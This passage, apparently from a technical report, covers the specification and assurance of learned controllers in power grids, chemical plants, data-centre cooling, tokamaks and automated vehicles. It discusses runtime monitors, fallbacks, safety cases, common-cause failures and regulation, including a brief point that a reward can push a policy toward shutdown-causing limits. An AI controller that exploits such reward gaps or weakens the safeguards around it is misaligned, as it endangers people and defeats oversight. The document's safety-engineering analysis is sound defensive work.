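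American regulators are moving towards binding rules for data centres. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) concludes that NERC must act now on the risks from large computational loads. PJM reports that in July 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December. Requirements for staying connected during disturbances will probably follow in 2027. Texas has had such requirements since 1 August 2026, according to Savalia. These rules treat data centres as users of power and do not set requirements for AI that controls the grid.

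ERCOT is optimistic about machine learning that gives operators real-time recommendations. It is more cautious about large language models, which it considers promising for support under expert oversight but too unreliable for critical applications. This caution seems sensible for commands that nobody can check in time. For slower decisions, the main obstacle may be record-keeping. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

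### Requirements for a learned grid controller

These failures suggest rules that engineers can write in the notation introduced earlier. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real grid would need its own. V is the voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, and times are in seconds.

The first rule concerns the response to voltage. For the 100 MW plant that can absorb up to 33 Mvar, it could be

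always ((V > 1.04) → eventually[0,1] (absorbed ≥ 33 or V ≤ 1.04))

A plant with a fixed power factor of 0.98 breaks this rule if the voltage stays high, because it absorbs only 20 Mvar even at full output.

Ride-through means staying connected during a disturbance. Two rules might cover it:

always ((V ≤ 1.10 and V ≥ 0.90) → connected)

always ((V < 0.90 and dip_length ≤ 0.15) → connected)

A trip at 417.9 kV (V = 1.045) violates the first of these. The second covers each of the six dips in Virginia, however many came before it, so a scheme that disconnects after three short dips violates it. Equipment still has to protect itself from damage, so designers must confirm that it can withstand these conditions. They should also keep the protective relays separate from the learned controller.

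Savalia reports that when a data centre's settings are in doubt, planners in Texas should assume it disconnects if voltage stays below 75% of nominal for 20 ms and does not reconnect during the simulation. This cautious default applies until the data centre proves what its equipment can do. Planners could treat an untested learned controller similarly, by assuming its worst permitted response and checking whether the grid survives it.

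Limits on simultaneous action have to cover the whole group of controllers. Besides capping total gain, the operator can limit how quickly each plant changes its output, vary the delays before plants reconnect, and install a new policy version in one region at a time. For example, if 1,500 MW of data-centre load returns at 100 MW a minute, reconnection takes 15 minutes, which gives other plants time to adjust their output. Engineers should test these limits with many copies of the policy in one simulation, because the growing swings in the example above would not appear in a test of a single copy.

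Finally, each hazard needs its own fallback:

| Hazard | Response that could make it worse | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| High voltage | Shedding load, or cutting output at a fixed power factor | A fixed voltage-control rule at each plant, with automatic reactors |
| Low frequency | Disconnecting feeders that supply solar power | Shedding load on feeders that draw power from the grid |
| Growing oscillations | Reacting more strongly to each swing | A lower, tested gain, with a check on voltage afterwards |
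| Missing or implausible measurements | Holding the last command while the voltage changes | A local rule that uses a separate voltage sensor |

Hazards can also coincide. At 12:33:19 on the day of the blackout, Spain's frequency was falling while its voltage was high. Shedding 1,000 MW of load that absorbs reactive power at a power factor of 0.98 helps the frequency but removes about 200 Mvar of absorption. The emergency plan would have to connect reactors at the same time, and it should rank the frequency and voltage limits in case there are too few reactors to meet both.

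The controller should also record its measurements, commands and software version, with timestamps from a synchronised clock. In Spain, several disconnections happened so close together that investigators could not always determine their order. If many plants used learned controllers, investigators would need that order to tell which controller acted first and which only responded.

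## Specifying learned control in industrial plants

People usually have more time to respond in a chemical plant than on a power grid, and the plant has protection that works without them. If a controller lets the pressure in a vessel rise too far, a separate system shuts the process down. That system occasionally fails, so a specification for a learned controller has to limit how often the controller causes a shutdown, as well as state how well it must control the process.

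### The layers of protection

Suppose steam heats a vessel that normally runs at a pressure of 8 bar. A plant might protect it like this:

| Layer | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory control | around 8 bar | adjusts the steam valve to hold the pressure |
| Alarm | 10 bar | alerts an operator, who can close the valve |
| Safety shutdown system | 12 bar | closes a second steam valve automatically |
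| Relief valve | 14 bar | opens under the pressure itself and releases gas to a safe place |

Regulatory control consists mostly of PID loops, which calculate each command from the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They run on the plant's main control computers, called the distributed control system (DCS). The shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the DCS cannot disable it. It serves a similar purpose to the fallback in the Simplex design, but it stops the process instead of running it.

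A learned controller can choose targets for the PID loops or move the valves itself. Choosing targets is safer, because the loops keep holding the last target if the model stops responding. In either case, the controller must not be able to bypass the shutdown system or change the alarm settings, the shutdown pressure or the limits on its own commands. The surest way to enforce this is to make the shutdown system reject all commands from the computer that runs the model.

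The controller can still weaken a layer without touching its settings. If the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute, the operator has 20 minutes between the alarm and the shutdown. If the controller opens the steam valve so quickly that the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a minute, the operator has only 4 minutes. Designers commonly want at least 10 minutes before they count on an operator's response, so the specification should also limit how fast the valve moves. With the valve opening in per cent and its change measured over a minute, three of the rules might be

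always (valve ≥ 20 and valve ≤ 70)

always (valve_change ≤ 2)

always (shutdown → eventually[0,1] learned_controller_off)

### Safety integrity levels

Two standards govern most shutdown systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Both use safety integrity levels (SILs), which state how reliable a safety function must be. A demand is an occasion on which the process needs the function to act. For functions that face at most one demand a year, the levels are:

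| Level | Chance of failure on each demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

A level also brings requirements for how engineers design, test and maintain the system, so a good failure rate alone does not earn it.

Consider a shutdown system that fails on 1 demand in 200, which is in the SIL 2 range. The expected number of hazardous events is

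events per year = demands per year × chance of failure on demand

If the shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 200, a plant with one demand a year can expect one event in 200 years. If a learned controller pushes the process to its limits and causes ten demands a year, the plant can expect one event in 20 years, even though the shutdown system hasn't changed. To get back to one event in 200 years, the plant would need a shutdown system that fails on only 1 demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3 and usually requires extra sensors and valves. A controller that reduces demands to one every two years would lengthen the interval to 400 years.

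The tenfold increase assumes that each demand has its own 1-in-200 chance of failure. The shutdown system may instead develop a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and stay broken until the next yearly test. Each fault would then disable it for about half a year, so the chance that it is broken at any given moment is also 1 in 200. Ten demands a year would then cause an accident at most about once in 100 years, because the first accident exposes the fault. For functions that face more than one demand a year, the standards therefore use a different scale, based on dangerous failures per hour. One fault in 100 years is about 1.1 per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 range on that scale. A learned controller that causes more than one demand a year can therefore move the same equipment from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

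### A limit on demands

The same formula converts a tolerable accident rate into a limit for the controller. If the tolerable rate is one hazardous event in 100 years and the shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 200, there can be at most two demands a year. If pump failures and other causes already account for one, the learned controller may cause at most the other.

By the 3/n rule for failure-free operation, a plant has to run for three years without a demand to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit of less than one a year. Alarms are more frequent than demands, so counting them gives a faster check. If about one alarm in 20 leads to a demand, the limit corresponds to 20 alarms a year, and eight weeks without an alarm would be enough to support it. The ratio has to come from the plant's own records with the learned controller running, because more alarms may lead to demands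 when the controller acts faster.

The training reward can push a policy toward the plant's operating limit, because running close to the limit often saves energy. If the simulator restarts after every shutdown without a penalty, training won't discourage shutdowns. Developers should heavily penalize each simulated shutdown and report how many the final policy causes.

### The overfilled tank at Buncefield

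The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot north of London on 11 December 2005 shows how several layers of protection can fail together. According to the official investigation by Britain's safety and environment regulators, the level gauge on a petrol tank stuck at about 3 a.m. while the tank was filling. The control room alarms used the same gauge, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but staff had not fitted the padlock needed to keep its test lever in the working position. The tank began to overflow about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, and the vapour exploded at 6:01 a.m., injuring more than 40 people but killing no one.

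The operators had two and a half hours to stop the flow, which was plenty of time, but they had no warning. The display and the alarms depended on the same gauge, although they looked like two separate layers. No learned model was involved, but a learned controller that reads the same gauge as the alarms creates the same weakness. If it is set to raise the level, it might respond to a stuck reading by adding more liquid.

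A cross-check would catch such a fault. If a tank with a floor area of 500 m² takes in 500 m³ an hour, its level should rise by 1 m an hour. If the reading does not move for 10 minutes, it is about 17 cm too low.

The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Staff noticed and corrected earlier cases. If they had relied each time on a switch that fails on 1 demand in 100, the depot could have expected an overfill every two years.

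### A distillation column in Japan

The longest-running example of learned control in a chemical plant is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier, Yokogawa, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID loops and more advanced conventional control had not managed this.

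The companies trained a policy by reinforcement learning on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The policy then took direct control of the valves on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports that ENEOS formally adopted it after it had run for about another year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. The policy used 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than operators had used under manual control. The percentage saving for the whole plant is smaller.

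At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, an ENEOS manager said the policy had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Rules limit its commands, the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns remain active, and operators can switch it off. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that the policy works within 5% of the target level.

Staff interviewed there also recall that operators phoned during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had the means to stop it but seem to have been unsure whether they were allowed to. A written rule should let any operator stop the controller without asking, since a phone call adds to the delay.

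The supplier's accounts differ on how well the policy coped with changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the policy continued unchanged after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. The later account describes a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022, after such a shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. Neither account gives the number of alarms or demands before and after the change, which would show most directly whether the plant became safer.

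### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Several coordinated learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a chemical called amine. These gases typically include highly toxic hydrogen sulphide, so a loss of control could do more harm than an off-target level in a distillation column.

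Yokogawa trained and assessed the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15%, electricity use fell by about 5% and operators intervened manually far less often, though the detailed evaluation was still under way. Fewer interventions save work but do not show that the process stays further from its limits, because operators may also intervene less when they trust the system more.

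### Cooling Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that took over the cooling in several Google data centres. A 2016 version had only made recommendations, which operators found took too much effort to carry out. Every five minutes, the newer system reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain, then picks the most energy-efficient remaining action that meets the safety constraints.

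The system runs in the cloud, so its commands pass two checks. The cloud software compares them with limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checks them against its own limits. If the AI breaks a constraint, control returns smoothly to conventional rules, and an operator can take over at any time. Google also gave up some savings by keeping the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. The system's energy savings still rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months as the training data grew.

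Five minutes gives a person time to reject an ordinary command, but that can be too long to wait in an emergency. A densely packed data centre may overheat within minutes if cooling stops, so the local controls have to respond without waiting for the cloud.

There is little public information about the system's current form. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's AI cooling in the present tense but relies on a 40% saving in cooling energy from 2016, when operators still carried out the system's recommendations. The article is therefore weak evidence of how much authority the system has now.

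### Magnetic control of fusion plasmas

Fusion experiments use the fastest learned controllers in this group. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds a very hot gas, called a plasma, in place with magnetic fields. Stretching the plasma vertically improves performance but makes the plasma unstable, so a small movement up or down grows exponentially unless the machine's magnetic coils correct it.

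A learned controller first shaped plasmas in Switzerland's TCV tokamak in work published in 2022. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes new experiments that aimed to fix the controller's weak points, including limited accuracy, a persistent error in holding the target and the long time needed to learn new tasks.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, tested controllers on a larger American machine. A network with one hidden layer of 256 units reads the magnetic sensors and sends commands to 18 coils every 0.25 ms. It can take over in the middle of an experiment, so the team tested it at the end of other researchers' runs. A separate conventional loop, five times as fast, can keep stabilising the vertical position.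 In one run the team switched this loop off after the network took over, and control remained just as good.

The same run also tested the network outside its training conditions, with stronger heating than in the reference case. The network kept the plasma centred, but the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. A second group of controllers, trained with a different treatment of plasma pressure, coped better with changes in heating. For a future power plant, Subbotin and colleagues suggest defining a strict range of normal operation and activating machine protection whenever the plasma leaves it.

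The most recent test took place on EXL-50U, a tokamak in China. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 38% of a series of 251 experiments ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and that vertical movement caused 77% of these disruptions. Their learned controller ran in more than ten experiments, each time only within a preset window, after which the usual controller resumed.

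A comparison across seven experiments used the last 100 ms under the usual controller and the first 100 ms under the learned one. Average position errors were similar, typically 1 to 5 mm, and the learned controller used less coil voltage in all seven. The usual controller always ran first, so changes in the plasma between the two periods could explain part of the difference.

In one experiment, the learned controller ran for 200 ms. Its control became visibly worse in the second half, when the plasma current was falling and the plasma no longer matched the model used in training. The usual controller took over again only when the 200 ms ended, although the falling current had been an earlier sign of trouble. A better rule would make a steady current one of the operating conditions and return control as soon as the current starts to drop. The plasma moved a great deal after the handover,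 though Xing and colleagues do not attribute this to the learned controller.

A person needs roughly 200 ms just to react to a signal, so nobody could have stepped in during that window. Only the slower deployments leave a person time to act:

| Deployment | Pace of control | Can a person intervene in time? | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | operators acted every 15 minutes | yes, for slow changes in level | in routine use in 2026 |
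| Fadhili gas plant | not given | probably, for slow changes | under evaluation in October 2025 |
| Google cooling | a command every 5 minutes | yes, except after a sudden loss of cooling | described as in use in January 2026 |
| DIII-D | a command every 0.25 ms | no | experiments published in 2025 |
| EXL-50U | vertical motion within milliseconds | no | experiments published in August 2026 |

### Why incidents may stay hidden

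No well-known accident report lists a learned plant controller as a cause. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because so few of these controllers are in use. After four years without a problem on one column, the 95% upper bound on the rate of problems is still 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months.

The public would also never hear about most problems. If the shutdown system works on 199 demands out of 200, those 199 end in lost production and an entry in the company's own records, because reporting rules generally focus on injuries, fires and releases. Even after an accident, investigators may find a valve in the wrong position and be unable to tell whether a PID loop, an operator or a learned model put it there. Published accounts of industrial deployments come mainly from suppliers and their customers, who have little reason to publicize near misses. Regulators could learn much more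 by asking each plant how many demands its shutdown system had each year before and after it installed a learned controller.

### ISO/IEC guidance

The main international guidance on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. India adopted the identical text as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts uses of AI by their connection to the safety function:

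| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | part of the safety system, but without automatic decisions, for example for diagnosis |
| B1 and B2 | used only while developing the safety system |
| C | outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | outside the safety function, and separated and controlled well enough to have no effect on it |

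TR 5469 gives AI that raises or lowers the demand rate as an example of level C. To place a learned process controller in level D, the company would therefore have to show that the controller cannot make demands on the shutdown system more frequent, even if that system is wired separately.

The distinction matters because of a second scale, which classifies the technology by how well existing safety standards cover it. The standards fully cover Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, and no adequate methods were known for Class III in 2024. Deep-learning models usually fall into Class II or III. At level D, a company can apply the existing standards to a model of any class, and the model may keep learning during operation. At level C, learning must finish before the model goes into use, and a Class III model has no accepted route to approval. A cooling system that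 improves as it gathers data would therefore need a fixed, freshly tested version for each update at this level.

TR 5469 also describes a conventional supervisor that keeps a learned controller within safe limits. It warns that simple limits can be so tight that the controller does little more than imitate them. Simple limits can also trigger the supervisor too late. If the pressure in the example vessel keeps rising by 1.5 bar after the steam valve closes, a supervisor that closes the valve at 11 bar won't prevent a shutdown at 12 bar. It would have to close the valve below 10.5 bar.

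The document is a technical report, so it informs engineers but does not set requirements, as its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 of the successor covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI that helps to design or verify safety functions. Part 3 contains examples. The comment period for its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

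### Government guidance and the loss of manual skill

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary advice for operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends limiting AI that controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises plants to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and to log the AI's actions under a separate identity. Such logs would help investigators tell whether the AI moved a valve. The document also advises that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

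The advice on human involvement suits slow processes and the trial period of a new controller, as at ENEOS. It cannot apply to each command in a fast loop like the one on DIII-D, where the preset limits have to constrain the controller instead.

CISA also warns that staff may lose the skills they need when the AI fails. This is a particular concern at the ENEOS column because conventional automation could not handle the task, so operators who switch the policy off have to adjust the two valves by hand. They used to do this about 670 times a week, but after four years of automatic control, some of the people on shift may never have done it. The specification for such a controller should therefore require regular practice in manual control, which the company could provide on the simulator used to train the policy.

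## Judging the safety case

A plant manager deciding whether to connect a learned controller, or a regulator deciding whether to allow a driverless car on public roads, has to judge a system that someone else built. The developer usually presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because the developer wants approval, the decision-maker has to look for places where the argument could be wrong.

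### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops before it hits a stationary obstacle". Evidence might be a test result, a proof or an operating record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it often depends on unstated assumptions. A thousand successful stops on a test track support a claim about public roads only if obstacles on the roads are no harder to detect than those on the track.

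For the example car, the main claim might be that on dry, level roads at up to 20 m/s, it stops before hitting any stationary obstacle that was in its lane when it was 60 m away. Four claims could support this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the obstacle from at least 60 m | track tests with 40 kinds of object | real obstacles are no harder to detect |
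| The fallback takes over no later than 42.5 m from the obstacle | proof of the switching rule | a check every 0.1 s, and acceleration of at most 3 m/s² until the brakes respond |
| The brakes deliver 6 m/s² within 0.2 s | brake tests on sample cars | dry road, sound tyres, normal load |
| The fallback still works if the learned controller crashes | fault-injection tests | the two share no computer or power supply |

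The perception software has 0.87 s to confirm the obstacle, which is the time the car takes to travel the 17.5 m between 60 m and 42.5 m. A 1 s delay to suppress false alarms, like the one in the Uber car in Tempe, would be too long. The four pieces of evidence might not reveal this problem, so a reviewer has to check how the claims fit together as well as each claim.

Reviewers can also test a case by supposing that an assumption is false and working out the result. If a wet road cuts the braking to 4 m/s², the car can hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The case must therefore cover how the car avoids driving at 20 m/s on wet roads. The case is also incomplete because it leaves out pedestrians who step into the road and drivers behind who do not expect the car to brake.

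### A checklist for assumptions

For each assumption, the reviewer can ask who owns it, what detects its failure, what happens next and who may stop the system:

| Assumption | Owner | What detects its failure | What happens next | Who may stop the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles are detectable from 60 m | head of perception | logged detection distances, checked by people who label the video | a lower speed limit until new tests pass | safety officer on duty |
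| The brakes deliver 6 m/s² | head of maintenance | scheduled hard-braking tests | a limit of 16 m/s if at least 4 m/s² remains, otherwise repair | any mechanic for one car, safety officer for the fleet |
| The road is dry | head of operations | rain sensors, weather reports, wheel slip | the car slows down or parks | any remote assistant for one car, safety officer for a city |
| A check runs every 0.1 s | head of onboard software | a separate timer | the fallback brakes at once | the timer, without waiting for a person |

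An empty cell is a good reason to send the case back, but a filled cell can also be wrong. For example, comparing commanded and measured deceleration on ordinary trips does not adequately check the brakes, because a gentle stop at 2 m/s² does not show whether 6 m/s² was available. The table therefore lists hard-braking tests.

The people in the last column must be able to act without asking permission. Someone outside the company also needs the power to stop the system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used that power on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

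The answers also go out of date. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the recorded assumptions under version control and updating them along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. They list certification over a system's whole life as an unsolved problem. After each update, the developer should at least state which evidence still applies. For example, retraining the policy leaves the brake tests valid, but a new camera could invalidate the detection tests.

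### Do safeguards multiply?

Safety cases often multiply the failure rates of several safeguards to reach a very small number. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and the fallback each fail 1 time in 100. If either one can prevent the harm alone and their failures are independent, the rate of harmful events is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million hours.

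Now suppose 1% of the policy's errors have a cause that also disables both safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure. These errors alone would cause 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 event in 100,000 hours. That is about 100 times the rate we got by multiplication.

The first calculation also assumes that either safeguard is enough. In the Simplex design, the monitor has to detect the problem and the fallback has to respond, so both must work:

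| Arrangement | Independent failures | 1% of policy errors disable both |
|---|---|---|
| Either safeguard is enough | 1 event in 10 million hours | 1 in about 100,000 hours |
| Both have to work | 1 event in about 50,000 hours | 1 in about 34,000 hours |

A better monitor hardly helps against a common cause that makes both safeguards fail. If either safeguard alone is enough and the monitor fails only 1 time in 1,000, the failure rate with the common cause is still about 1 in 100,000 hours. The developer has to remove the common cause or add a safeguard that it does not affect.

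Safeguards can fail together because they share a sensor. At Buncefield, the display and the alarms both relied on the same gauge, which had stuck. They can also share a model. If the safety filter and the fallback both assume 6 m/s² of braking, both will fail on a wet road that allows less. Two networks with different designs may both miss an overturned lorry if they were trained on the same images and none showed one. Components can also share a map, a clock, a power supply or a faulty software update.

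The connections are easy to miss in a design that looks diverse. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that taxies using a neural network, which estimates the position of the centreline from camera images. Three monitors use satellite navigation, conventional computer vision and inertial sensors. The aircraft slows or halts when they predict that it will stray too far from the centreline. The team tested this with deliberately badly trained networks, such as one trained only on morning images and then used in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened.

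The assurance argument for this aircraft relies partly on the diversity of the monitors. But the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two, and the vision monitor can reset the satellite monitor's position, so a wrong estimate can spread from one monitor to another. Low sun could also mislead both the vision monitor and the network. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component.

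The Cruise crash is an example of a common-cause failure in a deployed car. Koopman explains that the car's diagnosis of the impact depended on how well it had tracked objects just before. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid much of the person from its lidar. Poor tracking therefore affected both the detection of the danger before the impact and the decision to pull over afterwards.

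A reviewer can ask for a list of each component's dependencies and look for any that components share. Engineers can then disable each shared dependency in a test and count how many safeguards fail. They should also measure the monitor's failure rate in situations where the policy errs, because a monitor that fails 1 time in 100 on ordinary roads may fail much more often in fog that also makes the policy err.

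Showing that common causes are rare takes a lot of data. If a developer observes 300 dangerous policy errors and none disables both safeguards, the 3/n bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such errors do. At one error per 1,000 hours, observing 300 takes about 300,000 hours of operation. To support the figure of 1 event in 10 million hours directly, the developer would need 30 million hours without an event, or almost three and a half years with 1,000 cars running day and night. A safety case that relies on the safeguards failing independently therefore needs a good explanation of why they fail for different reasons.

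### Standards for road vehicles

Three voluntary standards help developers of automated vehicles build a safety case. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should address. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a sensor cannot make out an object. The Cruise crash falls into this category, since Koopman notes that investigators identified no hardware or software failure. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including its training data. A reviewer can use these standards as a list of topics to look for, although following them does not prove that a car is safe.

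Binding international rules for driverless systems are close to taking effect. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a regulation that requires a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

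The forum adopted a parallel technical regulation for countries outside that agreement, such as the United States, which would have to write it into their own law. Its requirements include simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation sets no single performance threshold. This leaves much to the judgement of whoever reads the case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but considers them a starting point that will need refinement, not proof that the technology works.

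### Guidance for aircraft

ASTM published F3269, the aviation standard for runtime assurance described earlier, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Cofer describes an ambitious goal in which the US aviation authority would let developers change the complex function without recertifying the aircraft, as long as the monitors and the surrounding design meet the standard. That would suit learned controllers, which developers retrain often. The standard is voluntary, so it helps with certification only where an authority accepts it.

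The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2021 on machine learning systems that assist people, and extended it in 2024 to systems that work in a team with them. According to He and Schumann, its main objectives are that applicants provide measurable guarantees of how the model will perform on new data, decide whether the evidence about the model is sufficient, and reduce the risk in other ways if it is not. A runtime monitor with a fallback is one way to do this. EASA left more advanced automation for later, so the guidance does not settle how to approve a controller that acts without a person.

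### What human oversight means in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It does not generally require anyone to review each action, except that people must confirm individual results from remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. The people overseeing the system must, where appropriate, be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state.

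One of the Act's recitals, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, adds that oversight can include built-in limits that the system cannot override. This makes the duty workable for a controller that acts every few milliseconds. For a learned voltage controller on the grid, compliance might look like this:

- Engineers set limits on its commands, and separate equipment enforces them.
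- A monitor switches to a fixed voltage rule when the controller breaks a limit.
- An operator watches trends over several minutes and can switch to the fixed rule at any time.
- Staff review the logs and can withdraw the controller from service.

The stop function has to switch the plant to the fixed rule rather than simply disconnect it, because disconnecting it could raise the voltage, as happened in Spain. This reading fits the text, but no court has tested it because the duty does not apply yet.

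*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily show that human oversight works, though they can check documentation or accuracy. Unannounced drills would be more convincing than a checklist. If operators catch the staged fault in time in all 60 drills, the 3/n bound puts their miss rate below 5%, with about 95% confidence. The drills should cover only faults slow enough for a person to catch, and the safety case must assign faster ones to automatic safeguards.

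The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement also does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

### Which controllers the duty covers, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems in use before these dates generally stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear how much retraining of a controller would count as such a change.

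Only some parts of the AI Act apply directly to cars, aircraft and now machinery, so Article 14 can apply to them only through other laws. New EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, as IBF Solutions notes, requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within a task and range of movement defined beforehand. The Commission must add requirements that reflect the Act, including human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

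The new regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system that its provider intends only to optimise performance does not fulfil a safety function. That could exclude a controller that saves steam in a chemical plant, even though it might place more demands on the shutdown system. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out that such a system can still count as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. A reviewer should therefore ask what happens when the controller fails, whatever its stated purpose.

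| Document | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | a safety case for the whole product | voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | analysis of hazards without a fault | voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | a safety process for AI in vehicles | voluntary |
| UN regulation on automated driving | approval based on a safety case and a safety management system | due to take effect at the end of January 2027 |
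| ASTM F3269 | a monitor and a recovery function around a complex function | voluntary |
| EASA guidance | evidence about the model, and other safeguards where it falls short | guidance |
| EU Machinery Regulation | limits on self-evolving behaviour | applies from 20 January 2027, with AI additions by 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | effective human oversight | applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

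### Approval before release or self-certification

The UN regulation requires an authority to approve a vehicle type before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall later.

The main argument for prior approval is that a recall usually comes after something has gone wrong. The company in the example expected 1 event in 10 million hours but really has 1 in 100,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would have an event about every four days, so the mistake would soon be obvious, but people might already be hurt. A trial with ten cars would take more than a year, on average, to produce one event. An independent reviewer who noticed the shared sensor before approval could prevent the harm.

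Recalls can also fail, as the later school-bus and closed-lane incidents showed. The regulator may also be checking basic compliance when the cars are already on the road. Bode (2026) describes an NHTSA investigation into whether Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis, already deployed in Austin, complied with safety standards.

Supporters of self-certification can answer that an approving authority would have missed many of these faults too. Outsiders were unlikely to foresee that Waymo's new prediction method would make its cars drive past school buses. Developers release updates every few weeks, and a slow approval process could delay repairs as well as new faults. Approval may also make the company feel less responsible, or reassure the public more than the evidence justifies. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, each month of delay means more crashes.

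Self-certification works best when manufacturers have a clear test to meet. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants objective standards that let manufacturers know for certain whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA plans to define driving skills and tests for them, and aims to finish by the end of President Trump's term. The US Department of Transportation promises the first such standards in its national strategy, described in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September 2026).

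These tests would rule out plainly unfit cars, but they cannot replace a safety case. A car that wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 500 would complete 100 staged encounters without an error about 82% of the time. Developers could also tune their software to the published tests.

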